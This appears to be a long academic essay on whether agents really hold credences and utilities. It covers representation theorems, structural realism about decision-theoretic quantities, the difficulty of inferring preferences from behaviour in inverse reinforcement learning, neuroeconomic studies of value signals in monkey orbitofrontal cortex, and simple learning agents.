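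Meacham and Weisberg object that a mere ordering is not enough. With only an ordering, we could not say that someone thinks rain much more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another, a difference that might explain why only one of them says it will rain. We would also lose the explanation of why some choices take longer than others. These are good reasons to think that beliefs have degrees, but they come from what people say and how long they deliberate, and neither is part of a representation theorem.

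Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. In 2008, the philosopher Alan Hájek gave Zynda a reply he admitted was perhaps "flat-footed": credences like Zynda's do not obey those laws, so anyone who wants to allow them should restate probabilism. Elliott thinks this misses the point, because the laws of probability apply to mathematical functions, whereas credences are states of an agent. So probabilism can only mean that some probability function accurately describes a rational agent's credences. Another description that uses different numbers can also be accurate, just as a table can be both 2 metres and about 79 inches long.

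### Meacham and Weisberg's case against relying on the theorems

In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring an agent's beliefs and desires from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems neither explain what credences and utilities are nor justify maximising expected utility.

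In one thought experiment, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do so, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although they no longer match his actual credences and utilities.

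You could reply that a blow to the head can't do this, because minds don't work that way. But this is a claim about minds, and it does not follow from the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg consider several ways to support such a claim:

- The theorem's numbers might describe the credences and utilities of actual people. But many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, and won't do so to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Psychologists have also found reliable violations of Independence and Transitivity.
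- The numbers might be approximately right. But other theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, are just as abstract and predict people's choices better.
- The numbers might be right for anyone whose preferences did satisfy the axioms. Nobody has studied such people, and there are many ways they might work. They might have state-dependent utilities, for instance, or use a rule that involves no numbers.
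- We could define "credence" and "utility" as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Then most people have neither, because their preferences break the axioms.

The standard argument for maximising expected utility has the same gap, since obeying the axioms only requires that *some* probabilities and utilities fit the agent's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of Jones, for whom drinking a glass of fine whisky has the highest expected utility, but who pours it down the sink. He has done nothing wrong by this standard as long as his choices match those of some possible puritan.

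The philosopher David Christensen tried to fill the gap by adding a norm that people ought to prefer staking a prize on whatever they think more likely. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, only one probability function fits this norm, but many functions that aren't probability functions fit it too. One of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, gives credences of about −0.57 in rain and 1.33 in dry weather. Someone with these credences would still stake the prize on dry weather.

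This case against the theorems is compatible with realism, and the story about Holmes even assumes that there is more to his credences and utilities than his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg think that making sense of these quantities will take serious work in psychology. Their evidence weakens the argument from coherence, since people's choices are less coherent than that argument assumes. But regular departures from expected utility could have a common source. Cumulative prospect theory, for example, has its own quantities and combines them by a different rule.

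### Easwaran's alternative

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) starts from probability and utility and works out which preferences an agent ought to have. He thinks this is how most people first understand expected utility, and how they often apply it in practice. This approach also suits philosophers who think beliefs should aim at the truth and would find it odd to derive the rules for belief from its role in guiding action.

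Easwaran starts with a small set of clear cases, given by a very restricted principle of dominance. Roughly, under a dominance principle, an agent ought to prefer an option that is better however things turn out. He then extends this set by adding rules about when an agent ought to be indifferent. If an agent ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then it ought to prefer A to C.

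The rain bet can illustrate how such a method might work. Suppose it rains in three of ten equally likely possibilities, so the bet pays 10 in those three and 0 in the other seven. If the agent ought to be indifferent to moving utility between equally likely possibilities, we can spread the 30 units evenly, which gives 3 in every possibility. This is better than the sure 2 however things turn out, so the agent ought to prefer the bet.

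The argument here depends mainly on the rule about moving utility, which someone who cares about avoiding the worst outcome would reject. Easwaran counts it as an advantage that a theorist who makes the choices in Allais's example could change one rule without having to prove a new representation theorem. He also checks at each stage that the rules never require an agent both to strictly prefer A to B and to be indifferent between them, rather than assuming that the agent's preferences are consistent.

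With some natural assumptions, the method produces all the preferences that expected utility theory requires, and more. It need not rank every pair of options. For example, a life in the army and a life in the priesthood may be so different that neither is better overall and the two are not equally good. Easwaran does not claim to have refuted the orthodox approach.

His order of explanation suits a realist, who can start from an agent's credences and utilities. But his conclusions are about what an agent *ought* to prefer given those quantities. They do not show that the quantities cause its preferences. Some versions of the theory also do not need exact numbers.

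### Numerical, scalar and structural realism

A realist still has to decide which of the six versions of the rain example describe the same agent. Elliott distinguishes three answers.

Numerical realists think at most one set of numbers can correctly describe an agent's credences. If they are right, the six versions are six incompatible theories of the agent's mind. Elliott says students often start with this view because they imagine an agent with particular numbers in its head. He also thinks Hájek's reply makes sense only if we assume something like this view.

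Few people are numerical realists about utilities, since changing the zero and unit doesn't change any choice. Scalar realists apply the same reasoning to credences. Multiplying every credence by ten multiplies every expected utility by ten, which leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. So only the ratios between credences matter, much as the ratio between two lengths is the same in metres and inches. A scalar realist therefore treats the version multiplied by 10 as the ordinary version in other units, but regards the other four as different psychologies.

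Structural realism, which Elliott prefers, allows larger changes in how we assign the numbers. We normally measure length on a scale where joining two rods corresponds to addition, so a 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod make 5 metres. We could instead use 10 to the power of the length in metres, without changing anything about the rods themselves. The rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and the combined rod 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

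A change of this kind requires us to rewrite any law that mentions length. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to how far it stretches. An unstretched spring has a stretch of 0 on the normal scale but 1 on the multiplicative scale, so using the new number in the old equation would give a force where there is none. We would therefore change the equation too, and it would still describe the same behaviour. Elliott thinks Zynda's adjusted rule is likewise just the expected utility rule rewritten for a different scale.

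This is also his answer to weak realism. The numbers on a multiplicative scale for length don't add, but addition is still meaningful when we measure in metres. Whether a property of the numbers means something depends on the kind of scale, so a real feature of an agent's credences need not look the same in every description. The agent can really be more than twice as confident of dry weather as of rain, even though the numbers on one scale are 7.3 and 3.7, and 7.3 is less than twice 3.7.

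### Elliott's isomorphism test

Structural realists can't count every description of the same preferences as equivalent, or they would be constructivists. Elliott therefore proposes a test for when two decision theories are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. He applies it to whole theories, because a theory specifies how preferences would change if the agent's credences or utilities were different. In expected utility theory, any admissible credences can go with any admissible utilities, which is how the theory represents the two as independent causes of preference.

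In the simplest case, two theories pass the test if they meet two conditions:

- There is a fixed way to convert each quantity in one theory into the corresponding quantity in the other. The conversion is one-to-one, and each new number depends only on the old number.
- If we convert the credences and utilities separately, the resulting preferences are always the same.

Zynda's version passes. It replaces every credence *p* with 9*p* + 1 and leaves the utilities unchanged. Suppose the agent comes to care less about the prize, so that winning the bet is worth 6 instead of 10. On the ordinary version, the bet is now worth 1.8, so the agent takes the sure 2. On Zynda's, the bet is worth 3.7 × 6 − 6 = 16.2 and the sure option is worth 18, so the agent makes the same choice. The multiplicative version passes too, with values of about 63 for the bet and 100 for the sure option.

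The state-dependent version fails because of its utilities. A prize with an ordinary utility of 2 has a utility of 1 in rain and 3.5 in dry weather, so no fixed conversion from ordinary utility could give both values. The general theory of state-dependent utility also allows preferences that expected utility theory rules out. For example, an agent might prefer tea to lemonade when it rains and lemonade to tea when it is dry, even when the outcomes are the drinks themselves. Expected utility theory corresponds to the special case in which the weather makes no difference to utilities, and the agent with a credence of 0.6 falls outside that case. Elliott concludes that this agent has a different psychology from the one with a credence of 0.3.

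The rank-dependent version is less straightforward. On the standard reading, an agent has a separate attitude to risk, which has no effect if the agent maximises expected utility. An agent with a credence of 0.09 and a taste for long shots then differs psychologically from one with a credence of 0.3 and no such taste. Alternatively, the 0.09 and the risk function could together make up what the ordinary version represents as a credence of 0.3. The rank-dependent version would then describe in more detail one way to have that credence, though the 0.09 alone would still not be the same thing as the 0.3.

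This table shows which versions each view counts as saying the same thing as the ordinary version:

| Version | Numerical realism | Scalar realism | Structural realism | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zynda's 9*p* + 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplicative | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-dependent | No | No | No | Yes |
| State-dependent | No | No | No | Yes |

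Elliott's test gives a realist a principled reason to reject some alternatives without insisting on one set of numbers. But it only shows that the agents with credences of 0.3 and 0.6 would be different. They make the same choices, so we would need other evidence to determine which of them we have met, such as whether the agent says it expects rain.

### Quantities without a storage format

Structural realism is a substantial claim about what goes on inside an agent, but it leaves the storage format open. An agent could store the same credence as 0.3, 3.7, or 10 to the power 0.3. An agent that used 3.7 would need a different procedure from one that used 0.3, but a structural realist would assign them the same psychology if the quantities played the same part in producing preferences.

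Elliott does not think the procedure has to involve arithmetic. Multiplying credences by utilities and adding up the results is just one way an agent's preferences might come to fit expected utility theory. He suggests that credences are probably "patterns of synaptic interconnection", which we identify by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour. Such patterns could fail to meet the strictest definitions of explicit representation, since other processes might not read them as separate items.

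By this standard, Balance has a utility for coffee, whether or not we say its coffee wire explicitly represents one, but a realist description of Lookup would be false.

Realism also excludes some less extreme designs. An agent might store only the product of probability and utility for each prize in each kind of weather. For the bet, it stores 3 for rain and 0 for dry weather. For the sure 2, it stores 0.6 and 1.4. It adds these up to get 3 and 2, so it makes the same choice as an ordinary expected utility maximiser, but it has no separate credence in rain. If a new forecast raised the probability of rain to 0.5, this agent would need to alter the entry for every prize in both kinds of weather, whereas an agent with a separate credence could change that one state and the value of every bet on the weather would change accordingly.

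A realist needs credences and utilities to be separate causes that can vary independently. This limits how an agent can be organized internally, but many physical formats would meet the requirement.

### Maximisers, minimisers and Occam's razor

Zynda showed that an agent's preferences don't settle its credences if the rule for combining credences and utilities can vary. An agent's wants are just as uncertain if we don't know how well it pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* because some AI researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers in this field often assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic.

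Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy still has to work out both the reward function and the planner. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner could produce that policy whatever reward function it is given.

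Here are some of the descriptions that fit any policy:

- The person has a sensible set of wants and pursues them with typical human biases.
- The person has exactly the opposite wants, and a planner that treats every reward function as its negative.
- The person values nothing, and would act this way whatever the rewards were.
- The person gets a reward just for following the policy, much as in Shah's construction, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
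- The person gets the negative of that reward and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An agent facing the rain bet could be maximising values of 3 and 2 or minimising values of −3 and −2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem excludes the minimiser only because it assumes that preferred options get higher numbers.

More observation doesn't help, since the observer already knows the policy. Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest description, doesn't single out the sensible description either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the sensible description and its opposite are about equally simple. The last three descriptions are close to the simplest possible, because we can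 build each from the policy with a few extra lines, and any other description must also contain enough information to produce the policy.

They also argue that the sensible description is more complicated than these, because it has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate description of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, including in Allais's example. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could build in the answer by designing a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

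The consequences could be serious for a machine that tries to help people. Whatever the machine does, people's behaviour alone can't rule out a reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs assumptions about what people value or how rational they are, which it can't learn by observing behaviour. People presumably share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

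By Elliott's test, maximising some utilities and minimising their negatives seem to be two notations for one psychology, because changing the sign is a fixed one-to-one conversion. The danger would come from combining the reward from one notation with the planner from the other, much like reading a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. For example, a machine that maximised the negated utilities on the agent's behalf would pursue what the agent tries to avoid.

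The description on which the agent values nothing attributes a different psychology to it, because no one-to-one conversion turns every utility into 0. Altering an agent's workings can rule out that description, as it does for Averager, whose choices change with its stored utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who sees only behaviour, so their result does not exclude this kind of evidence. Such evidence would still leave some questions about people unanswered. Even if we found the state that makes someone overpay for chocolate, we would have to decide whether it was part of what she wants or a mistake in how she pursues it.

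## The storage view and the evidence from brains

The storage view goes further than realism because it requires explicit representations of what an agent wants. Averager has them, and people and other animals might too. Fodor argued that beliefs and desires could not cause anything without such representations, and neuroscientists have looked for them in the brain.

### Fodor's argument from mental causation

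Suppose someone walks to the canteen because she wants a coffee. She also has a friend who works there, and seeing him would have been a good reason to go, but it isn't why she goes today. In 1963 Davidson challenged philosophers to say what connects a person's actual reason with her action if the reason is not a cause of the action, and most came to accept that such reasons are causes.

Fodor had a theory of how reasons could be causes. As Chandler describes it, having a belief or desire means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation. The woman who wants coffee has a string of symbols in her head that means she gets a coffee. It is in her "desire box", Fodor's term for the causal role that makes it a desire. Another string, in her "belief box", means that the canteen sells coffee, and together the two strings cause her to go there. Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation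 without Explicit Representation", meaning that a belief or desire can cause behaviour only if some inner state explicitly carries its content.

Dennett's chess program seems to be a counterexample to Fodor's claim, because opponents could better predict its moves by supposing that it wanted to get its queen out early, although no inner state had that content. Fodor replied that his claim was only about "core cases". For comparison, people used to call many different liquids water, until chemists found that H₂O was responsible for the properties they cared about, such as quenching thirst. Muddy water now counts as water only in a derivative sense. Similarly, Fodor thought that explanations in terms of desires work because there are usually inner states with the right contents. We can still say that the chess program wants to get its queen out, but saying so does not explain its moves.

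This reply makes the argument depend on a discovery that Fodor had not made. We can't tell which desires are core cases until someone finds the inner states, just as chemists couldn't separate pure water from the rest until they knew about H₂O. Fodor was betting that a mature cognitive science would find those states.

The step from causes to symbols is also doubtful. Balance's coffee wire helps to cause every choice that involves coffee, but it is not a symbol in Fodor's sense. Fodor could deny that Balance has desires, but then the need for symbols would come from his definition of a desire, not from causation. Chandler is unsure why Fodor committed himself to explicit representation, but suspects he did so because he thought the mind works in an inner language.

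Even if Fodor was right, people might not store utilities. A sentence in a desire box has no strength, so his theory would need something extra to explain why someone wants tea more than coffee, and by how much.

### From "as if" to "because"

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had a sophisticated grasp of geometry but doesn't need one. Hayden and Niv (2021) cite this comparison in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* to show how cautious economists usually are about utilities. They contrast this caution with neuroeconomics, in which most researchers have assumed that the brain actually computes and compares values.

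The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher defended that assumption in *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011). He proposed that people actually compare values when they choose, rather than merely choosing as if they did. In his account, they choose as they do because some neurons compute a value for each option and others compare the results. He identified these values with a physical quantity, the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons.

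On Glimcher's reading, the theory of choice makes claims about brains, so evidence about brains could refute it. Gul and Pesendorfer would exclude such evidence from economics. Dietrich and List answer that the evidence available to a science grows as its instruments improve, as it did with the microscope, and they see no principled reason to exclude neuroscience.

Unlike a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a firing rate also has a true zero, when the neuron is silent, and a natural unit, one impulse per second. If Glimcher were right, the choice between 0.6, 60 and 34 as the utility of coffee might not be arbitrary for a particular brain.

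### Neurons that follow the value of juice

The best-known evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, explains how this task measures value. Suppose a monkey prefers juice A to juice B when the amounts are equal, but chooses each about half the time when offered one drop of A or three drops of B. One drop of A is therefore worth three drops of B to that monkey.

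Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons. Suppose the same monkey can have two drops of A or five drops of B, which are worth 6 and 5 if we measure in drops of B. The groups would respond as follows:

- "Offer value" neurons respond to the value of one particular juice on offer, so some follow the 6 and others the 5.
- "Chosen value" neurons respond to the value of whatever the monkey takes, which is 6 if it takes A.
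- "Chosen juice" neurons respond to which juice it takes, in this case A.

The neurons' response to value did not depend on which side a juice appeared on or which movement the monkey had to make to get it.

These recordings pass two of the four tests for explicit storage. The states are distinct, since particular neurons belong to particular groups, although the groups are physically mixed together. An observer can also decode the value of an offer from the recordings. It is less clear whether anything reads the offer value neurons. When two offers were close in value and the monkey's choice varied, small fluctuations in these neurons' activity predicted the choice slightly better than chance. We would expect this correlation if the neurons influenced the choice, but recordings can't show whether altering the neurons' activity would change it.

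The signals in offer value neurons also resemble the expected utilities that Averager holds briefly while it compares two options, rather than its permanent number for coffee. The recordings do not show where the monkey stores its lasting preference for A, which it likes three times as much as B. That preference could be stored in the strengths of connections between neurons, as it is in Balance.

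An experiment by Xie and Padoa-Schioppa in 2016 makes it even less likely that these neurons hold a permanent entry for each juice. Monkeys chose between juices A and B in one block of trials and between C and D in another. Neurons that had responded to A switched to C, although offer value neurons continued to encode offer value. The same cells therefore seem to respond to whichever goods are available.

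### Changing choices with an electric current

In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi and colleagues published experiments that altered the activity of these neurons. They delivered weak electric currents to three male rhesus monkeys through an electrode in the orbitofrontal cortex.

In the first experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, for half a second each. On about half the trials they received a fairly strong current of at least 100 microamps, during the first offer in some sessions and during the second in others. Across 29 sessions, current during the first offer made the monkeys more likely to choose the second. Across 25 sessions, current during the second offer made them more likely to choose the first and made their choices less consistent. The experimenters concluded that the current disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen. The monkeys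 could compare the offers only once they had seen both, so the loss of consistency suggests that the later current disrupted the comparison too.

The second experiment is more informative because it tried to *raise* values. Disruption shows that a brain region matters, but breaking almost any part of a machine changes what it does. Raising values was difficult because the neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so a current affects both kinds. The experimenters got round this by using range adaptation, a feature of offer value neurons. When the value of a juice varies over a wide range during a session, its neurons spread their firing rates over that whole range, so each extra impulse corresponds to a larger amount of value.

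For example, suppose that each group of neurons can fire at between 0 and 20 impulses per second. If the value of A varies from 0 to 10 during the session, each unit of value corresponds to 2 impulses per second. If the value of B varies only from 0 to 5, each unit corresponds to 4. Now let a current add 2 impulses per second to both groups. It adds

2 ÷ 2 = 1 unit to the value of A, but only 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 units to the value of B.

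So the current should push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range.

The monkeys saw both offers at once and received a 50-microamp current for one second on about half the trials. As predicted, the shift in preference between the juices was correlated with the difference between the two ranges in both monkeys. The correlations were 0.53 and 0.29, so the difference in range accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions, respectively. In 33 cases the experimenters ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the ranges, and the shift usually changed in the predicted direction. The monkeys also tended to respond faster with the current on. They normally respond faster when they choose something more valuable, so this is separate evidence that the current raised the values of the offers.

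This result does well on the altering test, because the experimenters predicted the direction of the change from a theory about what the neurons carry. It is less direct than editing Averager's number for coffee, since nobody could raise the value of one juice alone. The effect was also modest. And the prediction would be the same for any signal that adapts to its range and makes the monkey more likely to choose the corresponding juice, which might include a signal of how much attention each juice attracts.

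A later experiment bears on whether other processes read the values. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison of two offers without altering their values. Valuation and comparison therefore seem to be separate steps that involve the same region, which fits Averager better than Balance.

However, range adaptation is hard to reconcile with Glimcher's idea that a value is a firing rate. The same rate can represent a value of 10 in one session and 5 in another, so the rate alone does not determine the value. Whatever part of the brain uses these neurons' output must correct for the range, or the monkey's preferences would change whenever the range did.

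### Are the signals values?

Hayden and Niv accept that many neurons' responses correlate with value, but they deny that this makes the responses value signals. They define value strictly, as a single quantity that measures an item's worth on a scale common to all goods, whatever else is on offer.

One difficulty is that almost everything about an attractive option correlates with its value. An animal pays more attention to it, moves more vigorously to get it, and is more surprised if it doesn't come. Experimenters usually estimate value from choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with their estimates. A neuron might also just respond to which item is on offer. Suppose some neurons fire at a different rate for each of three options, with no connection to value. One in six will happen to fire most for the best option and least for the worst, and another one in six will do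 the reverse. Hayden and Niv point out that some orbitofrontal neurons fire less as value rises, and that most show no relationship with it.

Padoa-Schioppa's task varies the amount of juice, which helps fairly well to rule out the possibility that the neurons only identify its type. Such neurons would not distinguish two drops from four. Attention and vigour are harder to rule out, since they probably also increase with the amount.

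Another difficulty is that some signals depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to option B when the other option was better and strongly when it was worse. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options in turn and found that many neurons signaled the difference between the two values when the second option appeared. Balance's merged signal is also such a difference, so these neurons alone don't show that a monkey works like Averager.

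Defenders of the storage view have evidence for value signals that don't depend on the alternatives. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reports an experiment that mixed trials in which monkeys chose between A and B, B and C, or C and A. The neurons for B responded to its value in the same way whether the alternative was A or C. Hayden and Niv reply that most studies have found signals that do depend on the alternatives. Range adaptation may explain some of these, because neurons that adjust to the range of values in each session can respond differently to the same option in different sessions. The brain may also contain both kinds of signal, since a system that compares values has to represent the result of the comparison, which depends on the alternatives.

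Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons carry value, their response to two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a single picture that signals 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen the two pictures together. Neurons that only identify pictures would not be expected to respond alike. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had done this experiment. The closest result may be a 2019 study by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues, who offered monkeys bundles of two juices and found some neurons whose activity varied with the combined value of a bundle. This is good evidence that neurons combine different goods into one quantity, but it does not replace a test that uses unfamiliar combinations.

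Another problem is that researchers can change which item people prefer just by drawing attention to it, without changing what they get, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes too. Hayden and Niv conclude that these neurons may track preference instead of value. The two are hard to tell apart even in principle, because we would need to find neurons whose activity stays the same when expressed preference departs from value, and we have no independent way to measure value. This is a serious problem for the claim that the brain contains *economic value*. It matters less for the storage view in general, since a neuron that carries the strength of a preference would still explicitly represent that preference.

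Shi may have found that the values a monkey has in its brain for different juices can differ from the utilities that best fit its choices. Monkeys favoured their preferred juice more when they saw the offers one after the other than when they saw both at once, so a theorist would infer different utilities from the two sets of choices. But the responses of the offer value neurons did not reflect this difference, which arose late in the trial, after the comparison. The case rests partly on not finding a difference in the neurons, and needs confirmation from other laboratories.

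### Learning what to do without learning values

People can choose without putting a value on anything. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents, take the cheapest if it is clearly cheaper than the rest, and consider size only if it isn't. A well-known rule of this kind, the priority heuristic, reproduces the choices in Allais's example. When psychologists let people uncover information about several options, people tend to check one feature across all the options before moving on to the next. If they were working out the total value of one option at a time, we would instead expect them to check all the features of one option before moving on to another.

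Animals can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, a common design called the actor-critic has two parts. The critic learns to predict how much reward a situation will bring, and the actor has a strength for each possible action. The actor increases an action's strength when the action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and decreases it when the action leads to less.

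Hayden and Niv describe an agent of this kind that chooses between four actions. The strengths here are illustrative:

| Action | Drops of juice | Strength during learning | Strength after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third and fourth actions are equally good, but the agent ends up always taking the third. The agent's strengths after learning don't distinguish the fourth action from the first, so nobody could decode each action's value from them. The agent does contain one value, the critic's expectation, but it is for the whole situation, not for any option in it.

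Some experiments suggest that people learn like this. In a 2015 study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of another two was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them. This doesn't fit with their having stored how good each option was, but it does fit with their having learned to choose one option and avoid the other within each pair. They could also have stored a value for each option relative to its pair, so the result is stronger evidence against a common scale than against stored values in general.

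Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed in *Striatal Action-Value Neurons Reconsidered* (2018) how easily experimenters could mistake a learner without values for one that has them. They examined evidence that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, carry the values of actions. In most of these experiments, the values changed gradually as the animal learned. Firing rates also drift for unrelated reasons, and two drifting quantities often correlate by chance. Standard statistical tests treat each trial as independent, so researchers who use them identify far too many "value" neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the same tests to recordings from unrelated experiments and found "value" neurons there too.

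Their other objection would hold even if the statistics were perfect. They simulated a learner that adjusted its behaviour directly, without computing values, and found signals inside it that looked like values, because a learner's tendency to take an action usually rises with how good the action is. They concluded that the claim about the striatum needed new evidence, not that it was false.

Drift is a much less serious problem for the juice experiments, because the amounts change unpredictably from one trial to the next and a slow drift in a neuron's activity would not follow them. Those monkeys also had to respond to new combinations of amounts, which is harder to do with a fixed strength for each action. But they might still have learned a general rule for choosing that produced signals similar to values, so the simulated learner is a reason to rely more on the altering test than on decoding.

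### Preferences that people construct when asked

Different ways of asking people how much they value something often give different answers, which shouldn't happen if they had a stored value for everything. For example, many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but name a higher price for the second. From such reversals, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked rather than look them up, and that how the question is asked affects the result. The experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay supports the same conclusion.

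This is strong evidence against a fixed list of utilities that people consult for every purpose. It is weaker evidence against explicit representation, because a person could construct a value and then hold it explicitly while she chooses. Cummins made a similar point about chess programs, which may build a goal as they run. Padoa-Schioppa also thinks the brain computes values at the time of choice instead of retrieving them, and the neurons that switched from juice A to juice C fit this view well.

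Lichtenstein and Slovic's followers go further and hold, as Hayden and Niv describe it, that people work out a choice directly from the options in front of them, without ever assigning each option a value. The reversals are compatible with this, but also with values that depend on the question. To decide between these explanations, we would have to look for values in the brain while people answered both kinds of question.

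### Monkeys, mice, rats and people

The evidence also varies between species. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, gave mice a similar choice of juices. When they used light to switch off neurons in the lateral orbital area, which roughly corresponds to the region studied in monkeys, the mice chose much less consistently and the relative value of the juices changed erratically. As in monkeys, they found neurons that encoded the value of each option, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself. But these neurons represented options by location in mice and by juice type in monkeys. Two animals can therefore make similar choices and both have value signals, even though those signals are organised differently.

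Experiments on rats have produced conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex and found no effect on how rats chose between goods. They had already tried the outer part, with the same result. The method was working, because it disrupted the same rats in a task that required more and more work for each reward. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, used a different task and found that rats needed both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a part of the striatum to make economic decisions.

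The details of the task may explain the difference. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need this region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They suggest that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict many things, including value. On this view, the value signals in monkeys are real but come from a more general system. Switching off one region can't show whether Gardner's rats held values somewhere else or chose without them.

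The evidence is less direct for people. Shi cites many studies in which patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made choices that violated economic theory, and brain scans show activity that correlates with value. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the circuit he studied in monkeys probably also underlies human choices about careers and marriage. It might, but the stimulation experiments involved three monkeys choosing juice, and people choose careers without having experienced the outcomes.

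So monkeys probably do represent the values of the juices on offer explicitly, at least while they are choosing. The evidence for this comes from recording neurons with electrodes and stimulating them with currents. Axioms about preference could not have shown it, because Lookup satisfies them perfectly without storing any utilities. The monkeys' choices between offers close in value vary from trial to trial, so they do not satisfy the axioms exactly, but they have neurons that respond to the value of each offer.

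## What artificial agents show about stored utilities

An engineer who builds a simple artificial agent can list everything it stores, whereas neuroscientists have to infer from recordings whether a monkey's brain holds values. This makes simple agents useful test cases to consider before large neural networks, whose developers know how they trained them but mostly don't know what they contain.

### Three ways to build an agent that picks tea

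Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons, and the left one gives coffee and the right one gives tea. Three robots use it.

The first robot is a planner. Its programmer has written utilities of 1 for tea and 0.6 for coffee into its memory, along with a map of which button gives which drink. The planner predicts the result of pressing each button, looks up the utility of that result and presses the button with the higher utility. Its utilities are explicit for the same reasons as Averager's.

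The other two robots learn by trial and error. After each press, a training program sends them a reward, which is 1 for tea and 0.6 for coffee. The value learner keeps an estimate of the reward from each button. Both estimates start at 0, and each press moves the estimate for that button halfway towards the reward received:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate).

The first three presses of the left button give estimates of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and the first three presses of the right button give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. With more presses, the estimates approach 0.6 for the left button and 1 for the right. After training, the robot presses the button with the higher estimate.

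The policy-gradient learner has no estimates. It stores a single number θ, which fixes the probability *p* that it presses the right button:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Each press makes the same press more likely in future, by an amount proportional to the reward. With a step size of 1, a press on the right raises θ by 1 × (1 − *p*), and a press on the left lowers it by 0.6 × *p*. The robot starts with θ = 0, so *p* is 0.5. If it presses the right button first, θ rises to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62. If it then presses the left one, θ falls to 0.13 and *p* to 0.53. The average change from a press is

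*p* × (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × 0.6*p* = 0.4 × *p*(1 − *p*).

This is always positive, so *p* tends to rise towards 1. Suppose training stops when *p* reaches 0.99, which makes θ about 4.6, and the robot always takes its more probable action from then on. It now makes the same choice as the value learner.

| | Planner | Value learner | Policy-gradient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Tea 1, coffee 0.6, and a map of the buttons | Right button 1, left button 0.6 | θ = 4.6 |
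| Its choice | Right | Right | Right |
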